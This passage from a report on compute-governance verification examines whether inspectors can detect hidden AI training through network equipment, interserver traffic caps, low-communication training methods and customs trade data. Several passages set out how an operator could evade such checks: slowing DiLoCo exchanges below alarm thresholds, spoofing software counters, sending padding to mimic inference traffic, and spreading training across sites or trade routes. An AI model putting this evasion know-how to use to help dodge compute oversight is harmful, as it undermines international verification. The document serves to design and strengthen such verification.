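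A bitcoin mine partly converted to AI may be a better hiding place than an ordinary mine. Its remaining mining machines produce real mining traffic, its neighbours are used to deliveries of servers, and only the operator knows how much of the power goes to each use. An inspector would have to compare the declared number of accelerators with the network equipment and with the power supplied to the AI halls, rather than to the whole site.

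When a mining company acts as a landlord, its accounts may show a construction project but no switches, because the tenant orders those. When the company runs its own cloud, the network equipment should appear among its purchases, although a supplier may bundle it with the servers. Publicly traded companies tend to announce large AI contracts because investors want to know about them. A private or state-owned mine has less reason to publish anything, so a lack of announcements is only weak evidence that it isn't doing AI work.

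### Commercial clouds

A company that rents out accelerators can truthfully explain why it buys fast optics. In *Leveraging high-speed, rack-scale GPU interconnect with NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, the cloud provider Nebius describes racks of 72 accelerators on an InfiniBand network, with a dedicated network card for each accelerator. It presents the fast connections as an advantage for both training and inference.

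Large clouds also offer InfiniBand to their ordinary customers. Microsoft engineers Affaticati, Rastegari and colleagues describe its use in the HB and N series of virtual machines on Azure, the company's cloud. The HB series has no accelerators and is popular for scientific and engineering simulations, so InfiniBand has customers outside AI too.

A service that only runs finished models also has reason to buy servers with fast networking, because tensor parallelism causes heavy traffic during inference as well as training. In Nvidia's example, a single query to Llama 3.1 70B with about 8,000 tokens of input and 256 of output may require each accelerator to send up to 20 GB of partial results to the others. Sending that over a 400 Gb/s link would take 0.4 seconds, a noticeable delay, and a service handles many queries at once. This traffic normally stays on the scale-up network, but standard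 servers with a fast scale-up network often also come with a fast scale-out card for every accelerator.

Clouds also can't predict what their customers will want to run. With a full network, the same servers can train a model one month and run one for users the next, without the operator buying anything new. Purchase records show what a site can do, which for most AI clouds includes training.

An operator who uses a commercial cloud as a cover story still admits to owning accelerators, and under an international agreement would presumably have to declare them and accept inspections. Inspectors would then already know about the site, and could measure the traffic between servers to find out what the accelerators are doing.

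### A trial of traffic limits

In July 2026 Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a prototype of such a measurement, which they ran on their four A100s in two servers. They wanted to test "interconnect limits", which are caps on the traffic between servers that are high enough for inference but too low for training. A small program on each server read the network counters and sent the readings to a database every 15 seconds, and the researchers mostly worked with five-minute averages.

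Across both servers, they trained Llama 3.1 8B for 400 steps, along with a small version of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model. For inference, they ran an image generator, a video generator and a larger Llama model that answered questions. Training traffic between the servers averaged 1 to 3 GB/s, depending on the run. Text inference traffic averaged about 10 kB/s, roughly 100,000 times less. The image generator produced one picture every two seconds. Videos take longer to compute, so their bursts of traffic were further apart.

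Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 MB/s. For monitoring without a hard cap, they propose an alarm that goes off when more than 2 GB passes between the servers within an hour, which is a steady rate of about 0.56 MB/s. An image generator running constantly at its peak of 700 kB/s would send 2.5 GB in an hour and cause a false alarm. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect some operators to need a tailored threshold, probably including those that run busy image services. Operators would also need an exception for loading a model onto the accelerators.

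A hard cap of 1 MB/s works well against ordinary training. In one run, training the 8-billion-parameter model sent over 10 TB between the servers at around 2 GB/s, which took less than an hour and a half. At 1 MB/s, the same transfer would take about 116 days.

The researchers also tried to evade their own monitor with DiLoCo, a form of low-communication training. The servers exchanged data once every 500 steps, which cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The exchanges still showed up as bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, and the monitor flagged them.

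This result is only partly reassuring, because nobody tried to hide the run's bursts. Sending 100 GB at a steady 0.5 MB/s takes about 56 hours and sets off neither alarm. An operator could therefore have trained this small model unnoticed by accepting far slower exchanges. Training a large model unnoticed would be harder. One copy of DeepSeek-R1's gradients, at 1.34 TB, would take a month to send at that speed, so the operator would have to compress the exchanges heavily or make them very rare. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that they tried only a basic version of DiLoCo.

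Their measurements also depend on the operator's honesty, because the counters ran as ordinary software on the operator's own servers. The authors call this version "trivially spoofable". They monitored only the main Ethernet port and the PCIe connections, so they would have missed traffic on a second cable or the management network. Amodo, which built a similar prototype at about the same time, put the limiter on separate network processors, a step towards a device that the operator doesn't control.

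Another weakness is that all the models were small. Text inference also ran on only one server, while the training runs used both, which partly explains the large gap between them. The researchers also left out some techniques that commercial services use to speed up inference.

Finally, they didn't test some important kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, receives a score for each and adjusts its weights based on the scores. Most of the computing is inference, so the traffic may look like inference too. LoRA trains only a small fraction of the weights, so the gradients are smaller. Scher and Thiergart also worry that developers might one day use most of their computing power to produce synthetic training data, which a cap on traffic would hardly slow down.

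### Inference across many servers

Many commercial services now split the work of answering a question between different servers, which matters even more for the contrast with training clusters. During prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During decode, it writes the answer token by token, which mostly takes fast memory. Services separate these phases so that they can use each server fully. *ARK* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) names Moonshot AI's chatbot Kimi as one service that does this on a large scale.

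The two groups of servers have to exchange far more than text. While reading the prompt, the model stores intermediate values for every token, the KV cache, and the decode server can't start without them. In Llama 3.1 405B, the cache holds two sets of values for each token in each of 126 layers. Each set has 8 groups of 128 numbers, and each number takes two bytes. This makes

2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes per token,

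or about 250,000 times as much as the two bytes that represent the token as text. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, Lin and colleagues put the cache at 48 GB, enough to fill a 400 Gb/s link for nearly a second. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes a production system that sends the cache layer by layer while the prefill server is still working on the rest. This shortens the wait, but the amount of data stays the same.

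*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, gives the rates at which several models produce cache on a server with eight H200 accelerators. With 32,000-token prompts, MiniMax-M2.5 produces about 60 Gb/s, or 7.5 GB/s. The network has to carry the cache at this rate to keep the accelerators from going idle.

That is more than twice the highest training traffic in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment, and 7,500 times their proposed limit. It comes to 0.94 GB/s per accelerator, nearly as much as the average for Llama's gradients. An inspector who measured only the volume of traffic between servers could not tell this kind of inference from frontier model training.

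Some newer models produce less traffic because they use a hybrid design, in which most layers keep only a small, fixed amount of data however long the prompt is. With the same 32,000-token prompts, the four hybrid models in the comparison produce between 2.6 and 8.3 Gb/s per server. The researchers also used measured speeds to calculate the traffic for one of their own hybrid models, with 32 H200s for prefill. These accelerators would send 13 Gb/s in total, or about 50 MB/s each, which is a twentieth of the rate for Llama's gradients but still about 50 times the 1 MB/s limit.

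The table below compares the sites. "Machine" means one mining machine or controller, one computer with several graphics cards, or one server with eight accelerators (two in the prototype).

| Site | Port speed | Traffic per machine | Optics of 400 Gb/s or faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mine | 10 or 100 Mb/s | About 120 bytes/s at most | None |
| Former GPU mine | Usually 1 Gb/s | Probably below 1 kB/s | None |
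| Smelter or factory | Mostly 100 Mb/s; 1 to 10 Gb/s for cameras | Up to several MB/s per controller | None for production |
| Inference within one server, as in the prototype | 100 Gb/s | 10 kB/s for text, up to 700 kB/s for images | Common in commercial clouds |
| Inference with separate prefill servers | Often 400 Gb/s per accelerator | 0.3 to 7.5 GB/s | Yes |
| Training of a frontier model | 400 Gb/s or more per accelerator | About 8 GB/s for gradients alone | Yes |

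Bitcoin mines and factories have network ports thousands of times slower than a training cluster's, and they carry thousands of times less traffic. Commercial inference clusters may not differ from training clusters on either measure.

### Owning a network and training on it

Inspectors can still see much of the difference between inference and training if they look at groups of servers instead of single servers. The prefill and decode servers for one model belong in the same group, but separate copies of the model have no data to exchange unless they are training. A limit should therefore apply to the traffic between groups, with each group large enough to run a model efficiently.

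Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 accelerators, with fast links inside each group and only 1 Mb/s in each direction between groups. A group that size is probably large enough for some current services. Lin and colleagues mention a standard DeepSeek-V3 set-up that uses 96 H100s, split between prefill and decode servers. The caches would move freely within such a group, and only text would have to leave it.

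The limit would still have drawbacks for operators. At 1 Mb/s, loading Llama 3.1 405B takes about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow a fast connection at intervals, for example every 48 hours. Some services also store caches in a common pool so that any server can reuse them, and *Prefill-as-a-Service* proposes sending caches between data centres. Operators would have to give up these methods or use them only within a group. A group of 128 accelerators could also still train a smaller model without outside traffic.

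An inspector can measure the direction and timing of traffic as well as its volume. Gradients flow in both directions between all copies of a model at regular intervals, whereas caches flow mainly from prefill servers to decode servers, at times that depend on when customers send their prompts. These differences could help to distinguish training from inference at an honest site. A dishonest operator could imitate the pattern of inference by sending useless data, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment doesn't show how well an inspector would cope with this. Either way, the inspector needs access to the cables or to trustworthy devices on them.

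An operator who wants to show that a site does only inference could build it with less networking equipment. If 16,384 accelerators are split into separate groups of 128, each group needs only one 128-port switch. The site then needs 128 switches and 32,768 link ends, compared with 1,280 switches and 98,304 link ends for a full three-tier network of 64-port switches. It also needs a slow connection between the groups, which cheap equipment can provide. Most commercial clouds would still prefer the full network because it lets them rent the same accelerators to customers who train models.

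## Training with less communication between sites

Slow links between separate groups of 128 accelerators suggest that a site is used for inference, but only if the groups can't train one model together over those links. With the usual training method they can't, because all copies of the model average their gradients at every step, which takes about 134 GB/s each way for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1. But since 2023, researchers have developed low-communication methods that need far less bandwidth. By 2026, they had trained one model across four regions of the United States and another over ordinary internet connections.

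### One round of DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each group of accelerators train alone for many steps between exchanges. A round works like this:

1. All groups start with the same weights.
2. Each group trains its own copy of the model for H steps, on its own share of the text.
3. Each group compares its new weights with the old ones and records how much every weight has changed.
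4. The groups average these changes in an all-reduce and apply the result to the old weights, which gives all of them the same starting point for the next round.

If one weight starts at 1.00 and two groups move it to 0.90 and 0.94, the changes are −0.10 and −0.06. The average change is −0.08, so both groups continue from 0.92. Averaging the weights themselves would give the same result. Douillard and colleagues got much better models by adding momentum, which carries some of the movement from earlier rounds into each update.

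A set of changes is as large as a set of gradients, but the groups send it only once every H steps, so the total traffic falls by a factor of H. For DeepSeek-R1 with ten-second steps, an H of 100 would reduce the average traffic from 134 GB/s to 1.34 GB/s.

The disadvantage is that the groups' copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, and averaging copies that have drifted far may not produce a good model. This did no visible harm in the first experiments. On C4, a widely used collection of web text, eight groups did as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

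### Streaming, compression and asynchronous updates

A low average data rate doesn't help much if all the traffic comes at once. In DiLoCo, the accelerators wait while the groups exchange a full set of changes, which for DeepSeek-R1 would be 1.34 TB after every 1,000 seconds of training. A 10 Gb/s line takes about 18 minutes to carry that much, so the accelerators would be idle slightly more than half the time.

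Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, divide the model into fragments. The groups exchange one fragment at a time and continue training while it is in transit. Every fragment still crosses the network once every H steps, so total traffic stays the same, but peak traffic is much lower. Each update is a few steps out of date when it arrives. They recommend a delay of at most five steps, because longer delays make the model worse.

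This method is easy to get wrong. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), another team rebuilt the delayed exchange for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but without cutting the model into fragments. Training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and after about 500 with another. The method's developers hadn't released their code, and training failed even though the team had asked them for details, which someone training a model in secret could hardly do.

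The groups can also compress each change by rounding it to fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the traffic by another factor of four. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, found that rounding to 4 bits raised the prediction error of a 2-billion-parameter model by 0.09 percent. With 2 bits, the error rose by 32 percent and the model failed nearly all its image tests.

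Decoupled DiLoCo also removes the need for groups to wait for each other. A central program running on ordinary processors collects fragments from whichever groups are ready, averages them with more weight for groups that have processed more text, and sends the result back. If one group fails, the others continue, and it can rejoin later.

Google developed Decoupled DiLoCo mainly to cope with hardware failures. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, ordinary training did useful work only 27 percent of the time, or 58 percent if it could continue on fewer chips. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight groups of chips reached 88 percent. Large companies with nothing to hide therefore have a reason to adopt such methods, and low-bandwidth links between groups may become normal in commercial clusters.

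Douillard, Rush and colleagues also calculated the bandwidth needed to train a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centres, with one-second steps and accelerators that compute 95 percent of the time. Ordinary training needs 198 Gb/s, while Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 Gb/s, or 0.84 Gb/s with 4-bit changes. The requirement rises with model size and falls as steps get longer. DeepSeek-R1 has 134 times as many parameters, so with ten-second steps and 4-bit changes it would need about 11 Gb/s. That is much less than one 400 Gb/s port can carry, and a factory might well have links of that speed already.

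### Training across the United States

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a Google DeepMind announcement, describes a test of the method over real distances. Google trained a model of 12 billion parameters using eight groups across four regions, with 2 to 5 Gb/s of bandwidth between regions. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation over the same links. The researchers admit that this comparison is somewhat contrived, because anyone planning a conventional run on that scale would reserve more bandwidth. A more impressive result is that the run was about as fast as the same method with all eight groups in one data centre.

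The loss of quality was small. Douillard reports an average benchmark score of 64.1 percent, against 64.4 percent for ordinary training. The two methods also performed similarly in the paper's comparisons at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. But the paper cites a study by Acker and colleagues in which a version of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training. Using more groups may also reduce quality. When Google increased the number of groups from 8 to 16 for its 2-billion-parameter model, the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 33.6, though the researchers expect larger models and more training text to reduce the loss.

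### Covenant-72B

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, on 1.1 trillion tokens of text. Anyone with suitable hardware could take part, and a blockchain scheme rewarded useful contributions. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight B200 accelerators (one server). Each participant trained alone for 30 steps at a time.

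The software compresses the changes by leaving most of them out. It divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes from each block. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a reduction by a factor of 146. Google's test with 2-bit changes went badly, but here each participant keeps whatever it has left out and adds most of it to the next round's changes. Combined with the 30 steps between exchanges, this compression cuts traffic by a factor of about 4,400.

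Lidin and colleagues report that each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the accelerators were computing 94.5 percent of the time. They report that each participant's connection was limited to 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads.

These numbers are not quite consistent. Uploading one compressed set of changes, about 2 GB, takes almost two and a half minutes at 110 Mb/s. Downloading the sets of 19 other participants at 500 Mb/s takes another ten minutes. At those speeds, the accelerators would be computing only about 60 percent of the time. The reported 70 seconds would make sense if the limits applied to each of the eight accelerators rather than to the whole server. The connection would then be a few gigabits per second, which is faster than most homes have but easy for a business to get.

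The finished model is roughly as good as older models from ordinary clusters. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, it scored 80.6 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for Llama 2. Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as much text, but it dates from 2023, and better data since then could hide a loss in quality caused by the training method. Lidin and colleagues say that the comparison isn't fully controlled.

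The table compares three runs. INTELLECT-1 is an earlier model that another team trained over the internet, and its figures come from Lidin and colleagues. According to Google's paper, its experiments used on the order of a thousand chips, which suggests about a hundred for each of eight groups.

| Run | Parameters | Groups | Accelerators per group | Steps between exchanges | Time spent computing |
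|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 | 8 | 100 | 82% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | 8 | Probably about 100 | 24 for each fragment | Nearly all |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 | 8 or more | 30 | 94.5% |

### The distance to the frontier

The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts Covenant-72B at 4.8 × 10²³ operations and Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵, and cites estimates of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. By these figures, GPT-5 took nearly 140 times as much computing as Covenant-72B. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer frontier models have probably used more.

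Google's experiments were smaller still. Its 5-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens, took about 3 × 10²² operations, a sixteenth of Covenant-72B.

However, an agreement might set its limit well below the frontier. Rahman discusses a proposal to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Training Covenant-72B took about half that many operations, on equipment that hardly resembles a training cluster.

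### What each group still needs

Low-communication training saves bandwidth only between groups of accelerators. Inside a group, the accelerators still average gradients at every step, and those that split a copy of the model between them also exchange partial results at every layer. In Google's design, each group runs a smaller version of a conventional training job.

A group normally has to hold a complete copy of the model and the extra data needed to train it. A common set-up takes 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for the gradient and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. Covenant-72B would need about 1.2 TB, which just fits into a server with eight B200s. Llama 3.1 405B would need 6.5 TB, the entire memory of 81 H100s, before counting intermediate values, so 128 H100s per copy is plausible.

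Developers can also split one copy of the model across several groups, so that each group holds only part of it. But then the intermediate values for every token have to cross the slow links, and compressing those values makes the model worse.

The size of a group determines what an inspector can find. Covenant-72B used up to about 160 accelerators if every participant had one server. An ordinary two-tier cluster of that size needs about 640 link ends, but the participants needed none because the scale-up network inside each server connected its accelerators. A group of 128 H100s fills 16 servers and needs a scale-out network to join them.

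Dispersed groups can leave a different trace in their internet traffic. With 20 participants, each Covenant server would have sent and received about 39 GB per round, or roughly 30 MB/s on average, which is about 90 times the traffic of a 10 MW bitcoin mine. If a supposed mine had even one such server, an inspector could notice the extra traffic in the internet provider's records. If all the groups are in the same building, though, this traffic never reaches the provider.

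### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning may need even less communication than these methods, because most of the accelerators only generate answers to be scored. They send back text and scores, which use very little bandwidth, and need a new copy of the weights from time to time.

If a group of accelerators received all of DeepSeek-R1's weights once an hour, at two bytes per weight, the traffic would average 0.37 GB/s, or about 3 Gb/s. This is less than 0.3 percent of the traffic for pretraining the same model. Only the accelerators that compute the gradients would need a dense network, so the rest of the site could look exactly like a service for users.

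Answers from an outdated model are less useful for training the current one, so it is an open question how rarely the weights can change. Rahman considers reinforcement learning easier to spread across sites than pretraining, but his study focuses on pretraining.

Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model. A state could download an open one and never need the cluster that the networking evidence is supposed to reveal. Whether this breaks an agreement depends on the agreement's rules. The proposal that Rahman discusses also bans fine-tuning above 10²³ operations, so it would presumably cover a large reinforcement learning run.

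### Other ways to find dispersed groups

Rahman modelled a developer who spreads training over many small sites, and concluded that this is feasible even at frontier scale, but with a cost penalty that grows with scale. His model relies on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, so his results for frontier models extrapolate far beyond the evidence.

He recommends countermeasures that don't depend on finding a large building or a dense network. The first is a registry that records who owns, sells and scraps AI chips. Dispersed training is less efficient than training in a single cluster, so it requires more chips, which leaves more of them to account for. Future chips could also respond to signals from servers at known locations, which would help to verify where the chips are. A quick response would mean the chip is nearby, because signals can't travel faster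 than light. Most existing chips can't do this.

Financial investigators could look for large purchases that a buyer has split into small ones, as they already do in money-laundering cases. Rahman thinks this works well against private companies in market economies. His term "compute-related purchases" could include switches and transceivers, but he doesn't discuss either.

Whistleblowers become more likely as the number of sites grows, since each site needs people to install and maintain its equipment. Rahman expects whistleblower programmes to be very effective against private groups but much less so against states, because one country's programme can't easily reach insiders in another. Baker and colleagues warn that the value of these programmes depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. They also explicitly list ruling out large decentralised collections of chips,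 as well as hidden data centres, as a goal of verification.

Rahman's last proposal is to require registration of any cluster whose computing speed or memory exceeds a threshold. He says all registration thresholds so far count only computing speed, although memory limits the size of the model that a cluster can train. Developers could still disperse training, but they would have to use more sites or accept a worse model.

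He also recommends short-notice inspections and simultaneous visits to suspected sites. An asynchronous training run doesn't stop when it loses one group.

### How far the networking evidence weakens

A lack of fast networking equipment is now very weak evidence that no one is training a model of up to about 70 billion parameters. Covenant-72B shows that individual servers linked by business internet connections can train a model of this size. The servers could also be in one hall, joined by the 10 Gb/s links that a mine or factory may already have, so inspectors have to look for the servers themselves.

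A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs bigger groups. If each group has 128 accelerators on a single switch, the site has 2 link ends per accelerator, compared with 4 for an ordinary two-tier network and 6 for three tiers. Newer hardware could reduce the evidence further. Nvidia's NVL72 rack connects 72 accelerators by copper and has roughly 13 TB of memory, enough to hold a complete copy of the model during training. A group of one such rack needs no fast optics. But an operator claiming to run a bitcoin mine would find the rack at least as hard to explain as a box of transceivers.

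At frontier scale, the saving depends on how many groups can work together. These are three ways to connect 16,384 accelerators, with 64-port switches in the first two and 128-port switches in the third:

| Layout | Switches | Link ends |
|---|---|---|
| One three-tier network | 1,280 | 98,304 |
| 16 groups of 1,024 | 768 | 65,536 |
| 128 groups of 128 | 128 | 32,768 |

Google has tested 16 groups, but only with a small model. A 16-group layout saves a third of the link ends, but a single cluster with DeepSeek's eight separate planes needs exactly the same number of switches and link ends. Low-communication training therefore needs many more than 16 groups to use less equipment than the eight-plane cluster. The 128-group layout has more than six times as many groups as Covenant-72B, and nobody has publicly shown that a frontier model trains well with that many.

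A frontier run would probably still need tens of thousands of link ends, unless each group fits into one rack, but the link ends no longer have to be in one place. If the run is spread over 16 sites, each site needs only 48 switches and 4,096 link ends, which is a normal order for a small commercial cluster. An inspector would have to connect all 16 orders to see what they were for.

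## What national trade statistics show

National trade statistics combine the orders for a cluster spread over many sites, because customs authorities record goods crossing the border regardless of who buys them. Most governments publish monthly totals by product and partner country, which an analyst can study without the cooperation of the cluster's suspected operator, though these totals also include all other buyers' purchases.

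### How customs authorities classify the equipment

Traders declare each consignment under a Harmonized System (HS) code. The United States International Trade Commission (USITC) describes the system as a uniform structure for the tariffs and statistics of all major trading countries. The codes become narrower from left to right. Chapter 85 covers electrical machinery, heading 8517 covers telephones and other communications equipment, and the six-digit subheading 8517.62 covers a group of products within that heading. The first six digits are international, and countries add more of their own.

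Most networking equipment falls under subheading 8517.62 of the World Customs Organization's official list, the *Harmonized System*. The list describes this subheading as machines that receive, convert, transmit or regenerate voice, images or other data, including switches and routers. Many consumer products also fit that description. Base's *HTS 8517.62.00* (2026), a website's compilation of official American data, links the code to rulings on the Apple Watch, Amazon's Echo Show speakers and a Wi-Fi router module. JCtrans' *Wavelength Division Multiplexing Optical Transmission Equipment* says that in China the subheading also includes telecom equipment that sends several wavelengths of light through one fibre.

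The United States divides 8517.62 into three lines: modems, "switching and routing apparatus" and "other". The second line was introduced in September 2018 (USITC, 2018) and covers both data-centre switches and home routers. Customs records quantities in the first two lines by number of units and in "other" by weight.

China has a separate tariff line for optical transceivers, 8517.7950. The tariff website Treayo lists it under subheading 8517.79, "parts", with the kilogram as the unit. The line doesn't separate modules by speed, so it includes those for telephone networks as well as those for AI clusters.

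American customs officers instead treat transceivers as machines. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of optical transceivers from China* (2018) assigned a 100 Gb/s module for InfiniBand and Ethernet to the "other" line of 8517.62. A few months later, the agency's *The tariff classification of small form-factor pluggable transceivers from China* (2018) did the same for a slower Cisco module and a three-metre copper cable. The Chinese and American codes for the same module therefore differ even at the six-digit level.

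| Equipment | Six-digit code | Finer national line | What else it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical transceivers | 8517.79 in China, 8517.62 in the US | China: 8517.7950; US: 8517.62.00.90 | China: telecom modules; US: many other devices |
| Switches | 8517.62 | US: 8517.62.00.20 | Home and office routers |
| Network cards sold separately | Normally 8517.62 | US: normally 8517.62.00.90 | Many other devices |
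| Optical fibre and cable | 9001.10 or 8544.70 | Varies | Fibre for telephone and broadband networks |
| AI servers | 8471.50 | Varies | Ordinary servers |
| Accelerator cards | 8473.30 | Varies | Computer parts of all kinds |

The EU and Malaysia use the same six-digit codes. EU statistics go down to eight digits but have only one line for 8517.62. Malaysia's list, shared with its Southeast Asian neighbours, has separate lines for some product groups, such as modems. In either case, an analyst needs to check whether local customs officers classify a transceiver as a machine or a part.

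Product names can also be a poor guide to tariff codes. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Application for Further Review of Protest No. 5501-21-105519* (2025) put optical protection switch modules, which move traffic to a spare fibre, under 8517.69. Optical circuit switches like the ones in Google's TPU pods could raise the same classification question. The agency's *Internal Advice; Tariff Classification of Optical Fiber Cable Assemblies* (2018) classified certain fibre cable assemblies as machines under 8517.62.

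A separate line for transceivers in US trade statistics would help, and creating one doesn't require a new law. A committee considers requests for new lines twice a year. USITC's *Fall 2025 484(f) Statistical Reporting Numbers Under Consideration* (2025) and *484(f) Spring 2026 Statistical Reporting Numbers Under Consideration* (2026) include no requests for a transceiver line.

### Unit values and monthly series

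When cheap and expensive goods are counted under the same tariff line, the unit value (total value divided by quantity) can show a change that barely appears in the quantity. Suppose a country imports 100,000 home routers a month at $50 each. If someone also imports 1,280 data-centre switches in one month, enough for a three-tier cluster of 16,384 accelerators, at an assumed $40,000 each, the number of items rises by 1.3 percent, but the unit value goes from $50 to about $555.

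An industry study from the Chinese rating agency Dagong, *十五五”科技基建浪潮下的光模块行业研究* (王, 2025), reports that exports under the Chinese line for transceivers averaged more than 280,000 kilograms and $400 million a month between January 2024 and October 2025. That is roughly $1,400 per kilogram, or $140 per module if a module weighs about 100 grams.

Fast modules cost more than that. Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026) puts revenue from optical components for data centres at $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Lightwave's *Cignal AI says hyperscaler investment is “radically” reshaping the optical components market* reports that manufacturers shipped nearly 20 million modules in that quarter, which works out to about $385 per module. This is a rough average across several speeds, and the revenue may include other parts. Still, the difference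 suggests that many of the modules under the Chinese code are slow. If exports to one country have a much higher unit value than the rest, that country is probably buying for data centres.

Prices also change over time. Chinese customs data in Xinhua's *From optical modules to chips* (2026) show that the average export price of optical modules rose 23 percent in the year to March 2026. Judged by value, a buyer who imported the same quantity as before would seem to have bought 23 percent more. For fibre and cable, export value rose 263.8 percent and the average price rose 204.3 percent, so the quantity rose by only about 20 percent (3.638 / 3.043 ≈ 1.20).

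An analyst should therefore track both value and weight, and compare each month with the same month in earlier years, since holidays and annual budgets affect when orders are placed. Trade codes can also change. Treayo also lists 8517.7060 with the same description as China's current transceiver code, and it is probably the older number. If so, a series that used only one of the two codes would show a false start or stop in trade.

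### Comparing the two sides of a trade

A government hiding a cluster can falsify its own import figures, but it has less control over the export figures of supplier countries. Analysts look for gaps using mirror statistics, which compare both countries' records of the same trade.

Many gaps between the two countries' figures have ordinary causes. Importing countries often include freight and insurance in the value, while exporting countries leave them out. Goods that leave in June may arrive in July. The two countries may also record the same goods under different codes, which can create very large gaps. The Federal Reserve (2026) gives an example from July 2025, when Taiwan and the United States both recorded about $13 billion of trade with each other across three codes for servers, graphics cards and computer parts. The United States put most of it under 8471.50, whereas Taiwan reported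 more under each of the other two codes. An analyst who compared only 8471.50 would have found billions of dollars of apparently missing servers.

The solution in that case was to add the three codes together. This works less well for transceivers because the American code covers so many other products. According to Base, American imports under 8517.62 totaled $9.6 billion in January 2026. That total is only a rough guide, because the website's data on countries of origin are clearly faulty, but it is more than 150 times the value of the transceivers China reports selling to the United States in a month. American import figures at this level therefore can't be used to check the Chinese ones.

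### China's transceiver exports

China exported $61.6 million of optical transceivers to the United States in June 2026, or 8.7 percent of its worldwide shipments, according to The Business Times' *US ban on Chinese AI components unlikely to dent export engine* (2026). China's worldwide shipments were therefore about $708 million ($61.6 million / 0.087). Malaysia received $260 million, about 37 percent of the total, which leaves roughly $386 million for all other countries.

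The United States used to be the largest buyer, but its purchases have fallen sharply since early 2025. This doesn't necessarily mean American companies are building fewer clusters, because Chinese customs data don't include sales from Chinese manufacturers' factories abroad. 王 mentions one such factory in Thailand that can make 150,000 to 200,000 fast modules a month.

The worldwide figures support the same conclusion. At the June rate, China exports about $2.1 billion of transceivers every three months, little more than a quarter of the worldwide revenue that Cignal AI reports for the first three months of the year. Chinese companies have more than half of the world market for fast modules, so many of their modules must never cross the Chinese border, either because they are made in foreign factories or because they are sold to customers in China.

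Malaysia's share is large partly because companies are building many data centres there. At $385 each, $260 million a month buys about 675,000 modules, enough for 225,000 accelerators in a three-tier network that uses three twin-port modules per accelerator. But to use them all, Malaysia would have to add 225 MW of AI data centres each month, at 10 MW per 10,000 accelerators. Some of the modules probably go into ordinary data centres, into equipment that factories assemble in Malaysia, or on to other countries. The export figures show only where a shipment was going when it left China.

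In August 2026 American regulators were drafting a ban on new models of Chinese transceivers, which could change these routes again. The Business Times quotes an analyst who thinks manufacturers might avoid the ban by shipping through Southeast Asia, depending on how the rule defines a Chinese product. Exports to that region would then rise even if nobody built AI clusters there.

### Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia

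Taiwan, where companies assemble many of the world's AI servers, recorded a similar surge a year earlier. 3DTested's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* cites official figures of $1,874 million for computer exports to Malaysia in March 2025, compared with $402 million in March 2024 and $3.4 million in March 2023. Exports of computer parts, which include accelerator cards, quadrupled within a year but reached only $61 million.

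These figures cover the whole of heading 8471, from cheap laptops to AI servers. A sudden increase of nearly $1.5 billion in monthly exports is probably due to servers rather than laptops, but the series can't show who received them or why. Companies may have wanted them for data centres in Malaysia, stockpiled them before an American export rule due to take effect on 15 May 2025, or sent them on to China.

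Some servers certainly took that last route. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) describes a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia accelerators found in a Shanghai data centre. The manufacturer, Gigabyte, said it had delivered the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 with all the required permits. Taiwan's statistics would have correctly shown an export to Malaysia. But one rack isn't enough to estimate what share of the surge went to China, and this one arrived months after March 2025.

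The surge also came during a general boom. Taiwan's total exports reached a record $82.4 billion in August 2026, 41 percent more than a year earlier, according to Business Today's *Taiwan’s Surging Exports Spillover To Malaysia’s E&E Sector* (2026). An analyst who used a 2023 average as the baseline would find suspicious growth almost everywhere. Policy changes can also reverse the trend suddenly. In November 2026, after the United States tightened its licensing rules, Nvidia reportedly told its partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia and three of its neighbours.

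### How large a cluster the figures could reveal

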